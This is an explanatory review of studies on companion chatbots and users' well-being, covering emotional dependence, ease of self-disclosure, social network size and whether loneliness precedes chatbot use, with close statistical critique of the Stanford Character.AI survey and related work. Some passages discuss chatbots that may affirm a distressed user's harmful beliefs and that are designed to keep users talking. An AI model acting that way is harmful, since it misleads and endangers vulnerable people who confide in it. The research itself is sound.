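The questionnaire had no scale for emotional reliance, but participants described it when asked about both the good and bad effects chatbots had had on them. One called chatting an "unhealthy coping mechanism for loneliness" that gave immediate gratification and took up hours. Another had become more dependent on chatbots for emotional support and found it harder to seek help from friends, family or professionals. A third had avoided responsibilities to chat and, when the site went down, kept refreshing the page until it came back.

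Other participants wrote about comfort. One said that chatbots helped with panic attacks better than humans did, and that they could vent to them without bothering anyone. A person who had lost someone close felt they were gaining a new friend. Another said they formed no real connection with the chatbots, but that joking with them eased the loneliness and made it easier to get through the day.

A person can both find comfort in a chatbot and depend on it. One participant used to feel uneasy when unable to talk to a particular character. When feeling low, this participant still sometimes wants to chat to feel better, but then remembers that the character is fictional and feels lonelier.

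These answers show that both experiences occur, but they are poor evidence of how common each is. The survey asked everyone for a negative influence, which encourages people to think of one, although some replied that there was none. A few answers don't describe the participant's life. One participant wrote that mental health chatbots provide strategies users can apply in their daily lives, which reads like a product description.

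Nguyen and colleagues looked for signs of overreliance in what 110 adults typed to chatbots. They found at least one sign in 63.2% of the 114 conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Signs of harm to the person or their relationships appeared in 10.5% of conversations. Repeatedly asking a chatbot for reassurance is therefore a possible warning sign, but most conversations with such signs showed no visible harm. The true rate of harm could be higher, because transcripts may not show harm that happens outside the chat.

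The closest comparison that relates a direct measure of dependence to loneliness is a survey of 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, reported in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026). The 168 who used AI for companionship rated how far they agreed that they relied on it to calm down when upset, felt unsettled when it was unavailable, found it hard to stop or limit conversations, and struggled to manage their emotions without it. The dependence score is the average of these four ratings, from 1 to 5.

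Among people with average social ties, companionship users scored 1.2 points lower than non-users on a loneliness scale from 3 to 9. Among the users, however, each additional point of dependence was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness. Chen and colleagues controlled for how often people used AI, so frequency of use alone does not explain this difference. If two people chat equally often, the one who generally agrees with the four dependence statements (a 4) would be expected to score 1.5 points higher on loneliness than the one who generally disagrees (a 2).

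Companionship users in Guangzhou were less lonely than people who did not use AI for company, many of whom may not have used it at all. This doesn't contradict the Stanford results, which compared Character.AI users with one another. The people in Guangzhou were also much older, and they counted as users if they had turned to AI for even one companionship purpose in the past three months. Like the Stanford study, the Guangzhou study surveyed people only once, so lonelier people may have come to depend on AI more.

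The result on dependence is more useful for interpreting the American data. If something similar holds on Character.AI, the 133 people who named companionship as their main purpose would include some who enjoy the company but can do without it, and others who can't settle down until they log in. Average well-being would hide a large difference between these two groups. The intensity score can't show that difference, because it mostly reflects time and pride and barely covers missing the chatbot.

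Emotional conversation also did not go with greater dependence in an experiment with ChatGPT. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 981 adults who talked to it daily for four weeks. Their emotional dependence was low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up more dependent. At equal time spent, those randomly assigned to personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, ended up slightly less dependent, by 0.06 points, than those who could talk about anything. This difference faded among people who chatted for longer each day.

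## Telling a chatbot personal problems

Self-disclosure means revealing personal thoughts, feelings or experiences to someone else. It varies in breadth, the range of topics a person talks about, and in depth, how private those topics are. Telling a colleague that your marriage ended, for example, is deeper than telling them that you moved house. The distinction between breadth and depth comes from social penetration theory, a 1973 account of how relationships develop, which Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) summarize in *Beyond Small Talk*.

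### Why confiding brings people together

*Self-disclosure and liking* (Collins and Miller, 1994) pooled the research and found that people who confide tend to be liked more, that people confide more in those they already like, and that confiding in someone makes people like that person more.

The last two effects can occur with a chatbot. A user may tell more to a character they enjoy, and then grow fonder of it because they have confided in it, however the chatbot responds. The first effect requires a listener who can like people.

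When one person confides in another, the other usually responds with a disclosure of similar depth. *Taking turns* (Sprecher, Treger and colleagues, 2013) found that strangers liked each other more when disclosure was reciprocal. *The benefits of turn-taking reciprocal self-disclosure in get-acquainted interactions* (Sprecher and Treger, 2015) compared pairs who took turns within a conversation with pairs in which one person talked while the other listened, then swapped roles in a second conversation. The pairs who took turns felt more attracted to each other, especially after the first conversation, when one person in each of the other pairs had only listened.

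In *Intimacy as an interpersonal process* (1998), Laurenceau, Barrett and Pietromonaco had people fill in a diary right after their social interactions for one or two weeks. Intimacy depended on what both people disclosed and on how responsive the partner seemed.

Chatbots are good at seeming responsive. *Tailored to you* (2026) compares agreeable, validating chatbots to "openers", people whose attentiveness gets others to talk about themselves. Typing may also encourage people to confide. In *From Perception to Behavior*, Jiang, Bazarova and Hancock proposed that people perceive a disclosure as more intimate in a text chat than face to face, and so respond with a more intimate one. Hancock also co-wrote the Stanford study.

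Most of this research is about liking and closeness rather than well-being. But the Stanford team cites many studies that link disclosure between people to better well-being, so a negative link between disclosure to chatbots and well-being would be a notable exception.

### Being willing to confide and having confided

The study's main measure of disclosure is the average of seven statements, which participants rated on the same seven-point scale as the well-being items. The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* lists them. The wording here is slightly shortened:

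| Statement | Mean |
|---|---|
| More comfortable disclosing personal information to a chatbot of the opposite gender | 4.50 |
| Can sometimes be more personal with chatbots | 5.11 |
| Easier to disclose personal information to a chatbot | 4.95 |
| Can be more open with chatbots | 5.29 |
| Less shy with a chatbot | 5.49 |
| Less nervous sharing personal information with a chatbot | 5.06 |
| Less embarrassed sharing personal information with a chatbot | 5.11 |

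The average score is about 5.1, so most participants leaned towards finding chatbots easier to confide in. The spread of the answers and their alpha of 0.89 imply a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. A participant one standard deviation below average therefore scores about 3.8, which is close to neutral, so "low disclosure" in the results mostly refers to people who find a chatbot no easier to talk to than a person.

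None of the statements is about what participants had told a chatbot. For example, a man who uses Character.AI only for detective stories might score 6 or 7 because he is sure he would find it easier to tell a chatbot about his debts than to tell his brother, though he has never done so. A woman who finds chatbots no easier to talk to than her sister might score 4, even if she once spent a whole night typing to one about her miscarriage because her sister was asleep.

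The researchers used a language model, Llama 3-70B, to sort users' messages in the donated chats by how much they disclosed. Messages with sensitive or vulnerable content counted as high disclosure, and those that mentioned the user without such content counted as low. The model's labels agreed with those of three human annotators 92% of the time on average.

The model's instructions were to ignore passing reactions such as "I am so tired" and anything a user wrote as a fictional character, unless the user was sharing real experiences through the role. This measure therefore screens out role-play more carefully than the emotional support theme does, although a model can't always distinguish a user's grief from a character's. The instructions also counted personal details such as age, gender or location as high disclosure, so a user who typed only their age and home town could fall into the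 same category as someone describing abuse.

These labels would be better for testing whether people who confide more are worse off, but the researchers used them only to find out what people talked about. For the well-being results they used the seven statements, so those results are about people who find confiding easy, whether or not they do it.

### Disclosure and well-being

Among people whose main purpose was something other than companionship, greater ease of disclosure went with very slightly higher well-being. Among those who used chatbots mainly for companionship, it went with lower well-being. Without the control variables, the equation in *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* is:

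predicted well-being = starting value + 0.08 × disclosure − 0.28 × companionship − 0.38 × (disclosure × companionship)

Disclosure is in standard deviations from the average. For companionship users the slope is 0.08 − 0.38, or −0.30. The table shows predicted well-being relative to a user of average disclosure with some other main purpose:

| Ease of disclosure | Other users | Companionship users | Gap |
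|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average (about 3.8) | −0.08 | +0.02 | +0.10 |
| Average (about 5.1) | 0.00 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| One standard deviation above average (about 6.3) | +0.08 | −0.58 | −0.66 |

Companionship users who disclose little report about the same well-being as everyone else. Their scores are 0.10 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero in a group of about 133 people. Companionship users who disclose a lot score two-thirds of a point lower, or half a standard deviation.

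About four-fifths of the change in the gap comes from companionship users scoring lower. The published intervals imply that their slope lies between roughly −0.53 and −0.07, which excludes zero. With intensity, the gap widened because the other users scored higher, while companionship users stayed level. So the survey's evidence that companionship users are worse off is stronger for those who confide easily than for those who chat a lot.

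The +0.08 slope for other users deserves little weight because it is tiny and its p-value, 0.049, is just under the usual threshold. The equation also doesn't control for how heavily people use chatbots. Heavy users are probably more comfortable confiding in chatbots, and among people with other main purposes, they also report higher well-being. Those two patterns alone could produce a slope of 0.08.

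The equation also omits network size. People with few confidants find chatbots slightly easier to confide in and have much lower well-being. But judging by the published coefficients for the whole sample, this would account for only about −0.05 of the −0.30 slope.

The result depends on how the researchers identified companionship users. When they used participants' descriptions of their relationship with chatbots, the interaction was −0.11, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.05. The slope was nearly flat for people who described a companion, about half the sample. The researchers also tried using the share of companionship sessions in the donated chats, but that model did not converge, meaning the software could not produce stable estimates.

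Chance is a less likely explanation here than it was for intensity. The interaction with stated purpose has a p-value of 0.002, which remains significant after correcting for all five interactions with intensity and disclosure that the researchers estimated. The negative slope may be limited to people who use chatbots mainly for company, but the evidence for this comes from a small group and one survey question.

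### What people confided

Emotional distress came up in 60.8% of high-disclosure conversations, suicidal thoughts in 18.0% and substance use in 17.5%. Some users described an anxiety about death that they couldn't explain. One recalled being called "bad" by foster parents and asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". Other examples in the supplement include recent bereavement, sexual assault, hallucinations and self-hatred.

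Low-disclosure conversations were more abstract. Philosophical perspectives appeared in 26.2% of them, and limits to the user's learning, such as trouble with mathematics, appeared in 12.9%. Some subjects, such as work stress, appeared at both levels of disclosure. The low-disclosure examples of work stress include career goals and workplace policies, while the high-disclosure ones include health concerns, pregnancy and anxiety.

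The 18.0% is the share of high-disclosure material in which suicidal thoughts came up, not the share of users who had them. If one conversation in ten contained high disclosure, suicidal thoughts would come up in fewer than 2% of all conversations. One person could also account for many of those conversations. The substance use category is broader than it sounds, since one of its three examples is about a parent's substance abuse.

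The donated chats do not represent all users' conversations. Donors tended to find confiding easier and to have lower well-being than non-donors, which would raise the share of distressing material. But they could also withhold conversations or remove sensitive passages, which would lower it. Nobody knows which effect was stronger.

Even so, some people clearly brought very serious problems to chatbots made for entertainment, which is concerning whether or not confiding lowers well-being.

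### Chatbots can't confide in return

Zhang and Zhao suspect three things may contribute to the lower well-being, according to Stanford HAI: chatbots can't share personal information the way people do, they may respond badly to emotional conversations, and their makers design them to keep users talking.

Chatbots have no personal lives, but they can easily write as if they did. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) describes two randomized experiments that tested how people respond to this, with 492 students in Germany. Each student spent about 15 minutes exchanging answers to set questions with an unseen partner. The partner's answers came either from real people or from fictional students invented by PaLM 2, a Google language model.

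In the first experiment, the researchers told all the students that their partner was human. After answering personal questions, such as what they valued most in a friendship, students felt closer to the AI's characters than to the real people (average ratings of 4.48 and 3.85). The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and social life than the real people's did, and students felt closer to partners who used more of these words. Students also used slightly more of these words themselves when their partner was an AI.

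All the partners' answers were written in advance, so neither the people nor the AI reacted to anything the students said. An exchange of personal stories was enough to create closeness, even when one side's stories were made up. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) reports experiments in which participants felt closer to an AI when it showed more warmth or empathy.

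People can feel close to a chatbot, at least for a short time, even though the relationship isn't reciprocal, but the lack of reciprocity could still affect their well-being. A friend who hears about a divorce can bring dinner, ask about it again the next week and later need help in return. A chatbot can offer sympathy, but the user's friends may never learn that anything is wrong.

This explanation does not easily account for why confiding goes with lower well-being only among people who use chatbots mainly for company, since chatbots have no real experiences to share with any user. Perhaps the missing reciprocity matters most to people who want a friend, but the survey did not test this.

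### Poor responses to distress

A chatbot might also make things worse by responding badly. A user who says that everyone would be better off without them needs a listener who questions that belief, but an overly agreeable chatbot may affirm it.

Kwok and colleagues tested how language models respond as conversations become more personal. They had one model play 42 invented people, each with a vulnerability such as a fear of abandonment. These characters opened up to other models by different routes, and the researchers compared the replies to equally personal messages.

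The model's replies differed depending on what the character had disclosed before, particularly in whether they accepted or challenged the character's view of the situation. The differences depended on the total amount of deep disclosure rather than any single confession. Most were still detectable several turns after the conversation returned to lighter subjects.

Kwok and colleagues also compared eight models with human supporters in a collection of emotional support conversations. For several behaviors, the models differed from people most consistently when the person seeking help moved away from personal subjects. For example, someone who admits to feeling like a fraud and then mentions getting a coffee may want a break from the topic, and a good listener has to judge whether to let it drop.

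These tests show that a chatbot's reply to a single message doesn't reliably predict how it will behave after a user has confided in it for an hour. They don't show that the replies harm anyone, because the users in the controlled tests were simulated and a reply can differ from a human's without being worse. The Stanford team had access to real conversations but did not rate how well the chatbots handled distress. Comparing the well-being of users who received good and bad replies would be a more direct test of harm.

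### People in distress have more to confide

The Stanford team also acknowledges that the trouble may come before the confiding. Someone who has lost a parent or is being abused has lower well-being and more to talk about, and may find it easier to tell a chatbot because it won't gossip, worry or get tired of the subject. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of how users describe such conversations, found that the conversations often began when people felt lonely, sad or cut off from others, and that anonymity was one thing that made it easier to open up.

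This fits the contrast between the two groups in the survey. When someone who comes to a chatbot mainly for company agrees that chatbots are easy to confide in, it may be a sign that they have something painful to say and nobody they want to tell. The same answer from someone who mostly plays fantasy games may have little to do with how their life is going.

The one-year follow-up gives this explanation some support. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for participants' earlier well-being and found no significant direct link between ease of disclosure at the start and well-being at the end (coefficient −0.04, interval −0.12 to 0.05). If confiding did lasting damage to most users, a clearer link should have appeared, although the interval is consistent with a small one.

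People who found confiding easier at the start also tended to find it easier at the follow-up, and this continued disclosure indirectly linked their initial ease of confiding to slightly lower well-being (−0.02, p = 0.048). Among the 331 people still using chatbots at the follow-up, those who found confiding easier at that point had lower well-being than their earlier scores predicted (coefficient −0.12). They also spent less time with other people in person.

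But these end-of-year measures all come from the same survey, so they can't show whether confiding or lower well-being came first. The follow-up also did not test whether disclosure mattered more for companionship users, so it is not evidence for or against the −0.30 slope.

The simplest explanation for the survey result is that people were distressed before they confided in a chatbot. This would account for the result even if the chatbot did no harm, but it doesn't rule harm out. A bad reply, or a month's delay in seeing a doctor, would matter most to someone who confides because they are desperate.

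### Reminders and referral to human help

The Stanford team recommends that chatbots that invite users to share personal matters make clear that they are not people, have no feelings or experiences, and can't replace human care. It also proposes software that detects signs of distress and directs users to qualified human support. Zhang and Zhao mention usage limits as another possibility. The article presents these as ideas for future research and does not test them.

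The second experiment by Kleinert and colleagues partly tests the reminder. The researchers told some students that their partner was an AI and others that it was human, but gave both groups the same sets of answers. Average closeness was 3.72 with the AI label and 4.17 with the human label, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Students who believed they were talking to an AI also wrote less, about 182 words instead of 198. But their answers were just as personal by the researchers' word-count measure, and they still felt closer to their partner after the conversation than before it.

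A label may therefore weaken attachment a little without making people more guarded. Its effect on Character.AI users could be even smaller, because they already know they are talking to software. The students saw the label before a single short conversation, and the researchers excluded anyone with mental health problems, so the experiment can't show how a distressed user would react to repeated reminders. A reminder could hurt some users, as it did the Stanford participant who felt lonelier after remembering that a character was fictional.

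A chatbot can refer people in distress to help only if it recognizes their distress. Llama 3-70B's 92% agreement with the annotators suggests that a language model can sort messages by how personal they are, but finding people in danger is a different task. A system would interrupt many users who only wanted to talk about an old grief if it reacted to every sensitive message, and it would miss some people in danger if it waited for an explicit mention of suicide.

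Checking one conversation at a time can also miss risks that come from a pattern of use. Zhang and colleagues argue that these risks can arise even when no single exchange is harmful, as when someone confides in a chatbot every evening and gradually stops seeing friends. They suggest designing companions that can join conversations with a user's partner, family or friends, to support those relationships instead of competing with them.

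## Whether chatbot companionship is worse for people with small circles

Character.AI users with small social circles report lower well-being than other users and are slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. Neither finding shows that companionship use is worse for them than for people with plenty of confidants. That claim is the most relevant one for deciding whether isolated people need a special warning.

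In the study's equation with both network size and companionship, people with about two confidants score 0.49 points lower on well-being than people with an average circle. People who use chatbots mainly for companionship score another 0.22 points lower. A companionship user with two confidants would therefore score about 0.71 points below someone with an average circle who uses chatbots mainly for something else.

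That would make isolated people who use chatbots for companionship the worst-off group even if companionship were associated with the same 0.22-point drop for everyone. To show that the drop is larger for isolated people, researchers need to find an interaction between companionship and network size.

### What compensation and substitution predict

If the social compensation hypothesis is right, chatbots should help most when people have few others to talk to, because another listener adds little for someone with eight close friends. A Stanford participant who had trouble making friends and keeping conversations going wrote that the chatbots' quick replies made them feel happy and valued. If such experiences are typical, companionship users with small circles should do about as well as other people with small circles, or better. Companionship users with large circles should compare less favorably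 with other people with large circles, which would make the interaction between companionship use and circle size negative in the study's equation.

The social substitution hypothesis is less specific about who loses most. People with a lot of human contact have more of it for chatbots to displace. One participant no longer talked to their husband, and another felt a little more introverted because chatbots had met some of their need to communicate with real people. If well-connected people lose the most, the interaction would again be negative. But losing an only confidant probably hurts more than losing one of eight, so isolated people could instead suffer most, which would make the interaction positive.

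A negative interaction would therefore fit both hypotheses. A positive one would count against compensation and fit one version of substitution. A zero interaction would mean chatbots don't help isolated people more than others, but it wouldn't show that they displace friends.

The survey also can't show whether chatbots replaced people's confidants, because it measured circles and chatbot use at the same time. Suppose a man had six confidants, spent a year talking mainly to a chatbot and now has two. The data show his current small circle but not the earlier loss, and the equation attributes much of his low well-being to the small circle. If chatbots harm people by shrinking their circles, adjusting for network size hides part of the harm.

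In the one-year follow-up, Zhang and colleagues looked at displacement more directly by asking participants how much time they spent with other people in person. People one standard deviation higher on chatbot intensity at the follow-up scored 0.17 standard deviations lower on in-person time. The figure was 0.14 for companionship, based on how participants described their relationship with chatbots. People who spent less time with others also had lower well-being.

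This is consistent with substitution, but multiplying the two links gives a difference in well-being of only about 0.02 standard deviations, or roughly 0.03 points on the seven-point scale. The researchers also asked about in-person time only at the follow-up, so they couldn't tell whether it had fallen or whether some participants had always spent little time with people. They do not report follow-up results on whether displacement was worse for people with small circles, and they list offline social support among the topics for future studies.

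### Companionship and network size

The researchers tested the interaction in *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the Stanford study, which they revised in May 2026. Without the control variables, the equation is:

predicted well-being = starting value + 0.49 × network size − 0.22 × companionship + 0.07 × (network size × companionship)

Network size is in standard deviations from the average, and companionship means naming it as the main purpose. The table shows predicted well-being relative to a user with an average circle and some other main purpose:

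| Network size | Other users | Companionship users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average (about two confidants) | −0.49 | −0.78 | −0.29 |
| Average (about four) | 0.00 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| One standard deviation above average (six or more) | +0.49 | +0.34 | −0.15 |

The gap is slightly wider for people with small circles, which is consistent with concerns about isolated users. But the difference is very small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the interaction runs from −0.14 to 0.28 (p = 0.51).

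The data are compatible with both ends of the interval, which describe very different situations. If the interaction were −0.14 and the average gap stayed at 0.22 points, companionship users with small circles would score 0.08 points below other people with small circles, and the gap among people with large circles would be 0.36 points. If the interaction were 0.28, the gap among people with small circles would be 0.5 points, and companionship users with large circles would score slightly higher than their peers.

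The interval is wide because only about 133 people named companionship as their main purpose, and few of them had very low or very high network scores. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, about 45 of the 133 had two confidants or fewer, and fewer than 20 had a score of 8 or more. With a margin of error this large, the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if its true size was about 0.3 or more. An interaction half that size could easily have been missed, but it would still mean a gap of 0.37 points for people with small circles and 0.07 for people with large ones.

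The other measures of companionship gave interactions even closer to zero. The preprint's first version reports 0.01 for the measure based on how people described their relationship with chatbots, and −0.02 for the one based on donated chats. The first result is more informative because about half the sample described a companion, so it compares two large groups. Its margin of error should be about ±0.15, as it was for the interaction between this measure and intensity.

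That would rule out a strong interaction among people who call a chatbot a friend or partner, but not a modest one. The average gap on this measure is only 0.14 points, so an interaction of 0.15 would be enough to double the gap for people with small circles and close it for people with large ones. The group who call a chatbot a friend or partner also includes many people who use chatbots mainly for fun.

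### How strong the evidence for "no difference" is

Because a non-significant result doesn't show that an interaction is absent, the researchers added two analyses that can provide evidence for a null result.

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here it was 6.55 in favor of no interaction, meaning the data were 6.55 times as probable without an interaction as with one. For someone who considered the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand, this raises the probability of no interaction to about 87%. Statisticians usually call a Bayes factor between 3 and 10 moderate evidence.

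The Bayes factor depends on how large researchers assume an interaction might be if it exists. If they allow for very large interactions, their hypothesis includes many values that the data rule out, which strengthens the relative support for no interaction. A rough calculation from the published interval gives a Bayes factor of only about 2.5 in favor of no interaction for someone who expected an interaction of around 0.3 in either direction, similar to the one the study found between companionship and intensity. That would raise the probability of no interaction from 50% to about 71%.

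The other analysis was an equivalence test, in which researchers choose a range of values they consider too small to matter and then test whether the data rule out everything outside it. Zhang and colleagues set the limits at −0.10 and 0.10. The test was significant, with the estimate 3.15 standard errors below the upper limit (t = −3.15).

At first sight this contradicts the confidence interval, which extends to 0.28, far above the upper limit of 0.10. On the scale of the published coefficients, the estimate of 0.07 is only 0.03 below that limit. The standard error is about 0.11, so the t-value should be around −0.3, and the test should have failed.

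The most likely explanation is that the test used a different scale, on which every variable, including well-being, has a standard deviation of 1. The product of network size and companionship is zero for the 88% of participants who didn't name companionship, so it varies little across the sample. Putting that product and well-being on this scale changes the interaction coefficient from 0.07 to about 0.02, with a standard error of just under 0.03, which fits the reported t-value well.

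The limits were lenient. On the scale of the published coefficients, the upper limit was about 0.41 (3.15 standard errors above 0.07), so the test ruled out an interaction larger than about 0.4 well-being points per standard deviation of network size. With an interaction that large, companionship users with small circles would score 0.63 points below their peers, and those with large circles would score 0.19 points above theirs.

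Many differences smaller than that would still matter to the people concerned. The study's interactions of companionship with intensity (−0.31) and with ease of disclosure (−0.38) both lie inside those limits, and the researchers treated them as findings. The survey found no evidence that companionship is worse for isolated people, and a very large difference is unlikely, but the evidence is too weak to show that circle size makes no difference.

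### How the claim changed between versions

In the first version of the preprint, from June 2025, Zhang and colleagues made the opposite claim. They wrote in the abstract that the link between companionship use and lower well-being was particularly strong among people who lacked human social support, and in the introduction that companionship predicted lower well-being "most strongly for users with limited real-world support."

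The results in that same version didn't support this. The table already listed the interaction as 0.07, with no sign of statistical significance, and the accompanying text called it negligible. The May 2026 version has the same estimate, adds the Bayes factor and the equivalence test, and reports no evidence that the link depends on network size. The change therefore corrected the summary and wasn't based on new data.

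The mistake is easy to make because people with small circles who use chatbots for companionship have the lowest predicted well-being in the table above. But they would rank lowest even if the two disadvantages simply added up. Anyone who relies on the 2025 abstract will still come away with the stronger claim that chatbot companionship is worse for people with small circles.

The first version also gave social substitution as a possible explanation for the missing interaction. Substitution could be happening, but the missing interaction is poor evidence for it, because the same result would appear if unhappy people with circles of every size turned to chatbots for company and the chatbots had no effect on them.

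### Heavy use and network size

The study did find a significant interaction between network size and chatbot intensity. The coefficient is −0.11 (p < 0.001). Leaving out the control variables again, the equation is:

predicted well-being = starting value + 0.25 × intensity + 0.51 × network size − 0.11 × (intensity × network size)

Both scores are in standard deviations from the average. For someone one standard deviation below average on both, the calculation is −0.25 − 0.51 − 0.11 = −0.87. The last term is negative because multiplying −1 by −1 gives 1. The table shows all four combinations, where "small" and "light" mean one standard deviation below average, and "large" and "heavy" mean one above:

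| | Light use | Heavy use | Heavy minus light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small circle | −0.87 | −0.15 | +0.72 |
| Large circle | +0.37 | +0.65 | +0.28 |
| Large minus small | +1.24 | +0.80 | |

Among light users, people with large circles score 1.24 points higher than people with small ones, but among heavy users they score only 0.80 points higher. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe intense chatbot use as weakening the benefit of having friends and relatives to confide in.

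Comparing heavy users with light users gives a more hopeful account. Heavy users score 0.72 points higher than light users among people with small circles, but only 0.28 points higher among people with large circles. Heavy use is associated with a smaller deficit for isolated people, as the compensation hypothesis predicts.

Both readings describe the same interaction of −0.11. An interaction is symmetrical, so if the link between friends and well-being is weaker among heavy users, the link between heavy use and well-being must be stronger among people with few friends. The readings differ only in the causal assumption behind them, which is either that chatbots reduce what people get from their friends or that chatbots make up for friends they don't have. Further analysis of this equation couldn't show which is right.

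Heavy users with large circles have the highest predicted well-being of the four groups, which counts against the statement in the first version of the preprint that intense use can lower the well-being of people with larger networks. By this equation, heavier use would go with lower well-being only for people more than 2.3 standard deviations above the average network size. They would need a network score above 10 out of 12, which requires roughly nine close friends and five relatives to confide in.

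Both readings may be wrong, because the interaction could come partly from how the questionnaire measures well-being. The scale stops at 7, and people with large circles already score high, especially on the statement about having people who give them support, where the median answer was 6. They have less room to score higher, so any link between heavy use and well-being would look weaker among them.

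The habit of agreeing with every statement, which raises intensity scores, could also contribute. Someone who strongly agreed with all six well-being statements would score 5, because the researchers reversed the scoring of two of them. If this habit is more common among heavy users, their well-being scores would cluster near 5 whatever the size of their circles, and friends would seem to matter less to their well-being.

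The hopeful reading also depends on the positive link between intensity of use and well-being, which did not appear among the people who donated their chats. If that link mostly reflects how people fill in questionnaires, the 0.72-point advantage of heavy users with small circles is not evidence that chatbots helped them.

### A similar test in Guangzhou

The survey of older adults in Guangzhou tested nearly the same interaction and found a clear result. Chen and colleagues measured human ties with the full six-question Lubben scale. The loneliness gap in favor of AI companionship users, in points on the 3-to-9 scale, was largest among people with the weakest ties:

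| Strength of human ties | Loneliness of AI companionship users compared with non-users |
|---|---|
| Lower quartile | −1.61 |
| Median | −1.14 |
| Upper quartile | −0.67 |

The difference shrinks by 0.59 points for every five-point increase on the Lubben scale (interval 0.35 to 0.83), which is the compensation pattern. At that rate, the difference would disappear about ten points above the average.

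The comparison group probably explains much of the contrast with the Stanford study, which surveyed only chatbot users. If role-play with a fictional detective keeps an isolated person company as well as confiding in a chatbot does, the Stanford comparison would miss that benefit.

The Stanford result for intensity is a closer match because it compares people by how large a part chatbots play in their lives. Like the Guangzhou survey, it shows a more favorable association among people with fewer ties.

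The two surveys also share some weaknesses. Well-connected people in Guangzhou may already have scored so low on loneliness that AI use could make little further difference. That would produce the same pattern as the limited room at the top of the Stanford well-being scale. Both surveys questioned people only once, so the isolated people who took up AI in Guangzhou may have been more sociable or resourceful than those who didn't. Chen and colleagues adjusted for health and digital circumstances, which should remove some but not all of these differences.

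Age could matter too. A 75-year-old widow whose friends have died and a 20-year-old student who is afraid of parties may each have two confidants. But the student has many more chances to make friends, and so has more to lose by spending evenings with a chatbot.

### The missing test of all three

The preprint reports interactions between each pair of network size, companionship and intensity of use, but not among all three. These results therefore do not show how people with small networks fare when they use chatbots intensively and mainly for companionship. Readers may still infer a three-way pattern from Stanford University's (2026) summary, which describes the link between intense use, small networks and poor well-being as strongest among people seeking companionship.

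Combining the pairwise results does not show whether chatbot companionship is worse for people with small circles. The interaction between intensity and network size comes mostly from people who used chatbots for purposes other than companionship, since they make up 88% of the sample. The 0.72-point advantage of heavy use among people with small circles is therefore weak evidence about companionship users. Among companionship users as a whole, well-being was about the same at every level of intensity.

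If the separate interactions simply added up, companionship users with small circles would have about the same well-being, or slightly higher, when they used chatbots more. A three-way interaction would mean that they don't simply add up. In that case, isolated people who spend every evening with a chatbot partner could be doing much worse or much better than the sum suggests.

The sample is too small to show whether chatbot companionship is worse for people with small circles. Of the roughly 45 companionship users with two confidants or fewer, perhaps half used chatbots more intensely than average. A few unusually happy or unhappy people could change the result for a group of that size.

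Researchers need more data to answer even the simpler question of whether companionship is worse for people with small circles. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.15, half the smallest size the Stanford survey could reliably detect, they would need about four times as many companionship users, or more than 500. At the rate of companionship use in this sample, they would have to survey about 4,500 Character.AI users. They could survey far fewer by recruiting people who already use chatbots mainly for company, as long as they also included enough other users with equally small circles.

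## Whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or follows from it

Character.AI users who mainly want company report lower well-being than other users, and at least four explanations fit this. Lonely people may seek out chatbots. Chatbot companionship may make people lonelier. Loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other, as when a lonely student starts talking to a chatbot every evening, stops going out and becomes even lonelier. Or something else, such as depression, may make people both lonely and inclined to talk to a chatbot.

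The explanations differ in what should happen over time, and in what should happen when chance decides who uses a chatbot:

| Explanation | Over time | Trial that gives people a chatbot | Trial that takes it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness leads to use | Loneliness rises, then use | No rise in loneliness | No fall in loneliness |
| Use leads to loneliness | Use rises, then loneliness | Loneliness rises | Loneliness falls |
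| Each feeds the other | Both sequences occur | Loneliness rises | Loneliness falls |
| Another cause produces both | They rise together or in either order | No rise in loneliness | No fall in loneliness |

A trial can't distinguish a loop, in which loneliness and chatbot use increase each other, from one-way harm, because it assigns chatbots at random, regardless of how lonely people are. Long-term surveys can look for loneliness that precedes chatbot use and for the reverse, but a hidden cause can produce either pattern. For example, if depression leads someone to withdraw from friends in March and download a companion app in June, loneliness comes before chatbot use without having caused it.

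If loneliness leads to chatbot use, chatbots could even be helping. Lonely people could feel better thanks to a chatbot and still be lonelier than people who use one for fun, just as hospital patients are less healthy than people outside, though treatment makes most of them better.

### Following people for a year

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on timing. Folk and Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults up to four times over a year. According to Hedrih, half lived in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia, and their average age was 40. Each time, participants said how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months, including advice on life decisions, regular conversation and companionship. Between 26% and 30% reported some social use. Participants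 also answered a single question on how emotionally isolated they had felt and completed a broader measure of social connection.

People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. More of this use also predicted more isolation at the next survey, which is consistent with each increasing the other. On the broader measure, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later decline in connection.

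The results on both measures therefore suggest that loneliness comes before chatbot use, but they differ on what follows that use. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the difference by saying that social connection is part of a fairly stable self-image, which a few months of chatting would hardly change, while a feeling of isolation shifts more easily.

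The single question may also have produced a misleading result. A woman who is usually lonely, and uses chatbots for that reason, might answer one survey after an unusually good week and report little isolation. Four months later she is as lonely as usual, so her loneliness seems to have risen after she used a chatbot, though nothing in her life has changed. A broader, steadier measure is less prone to this error, which would explain why the link disappeared with that measure. How much the error matters depends on how well the analysis separated people's usual loneliness from temporary changes.

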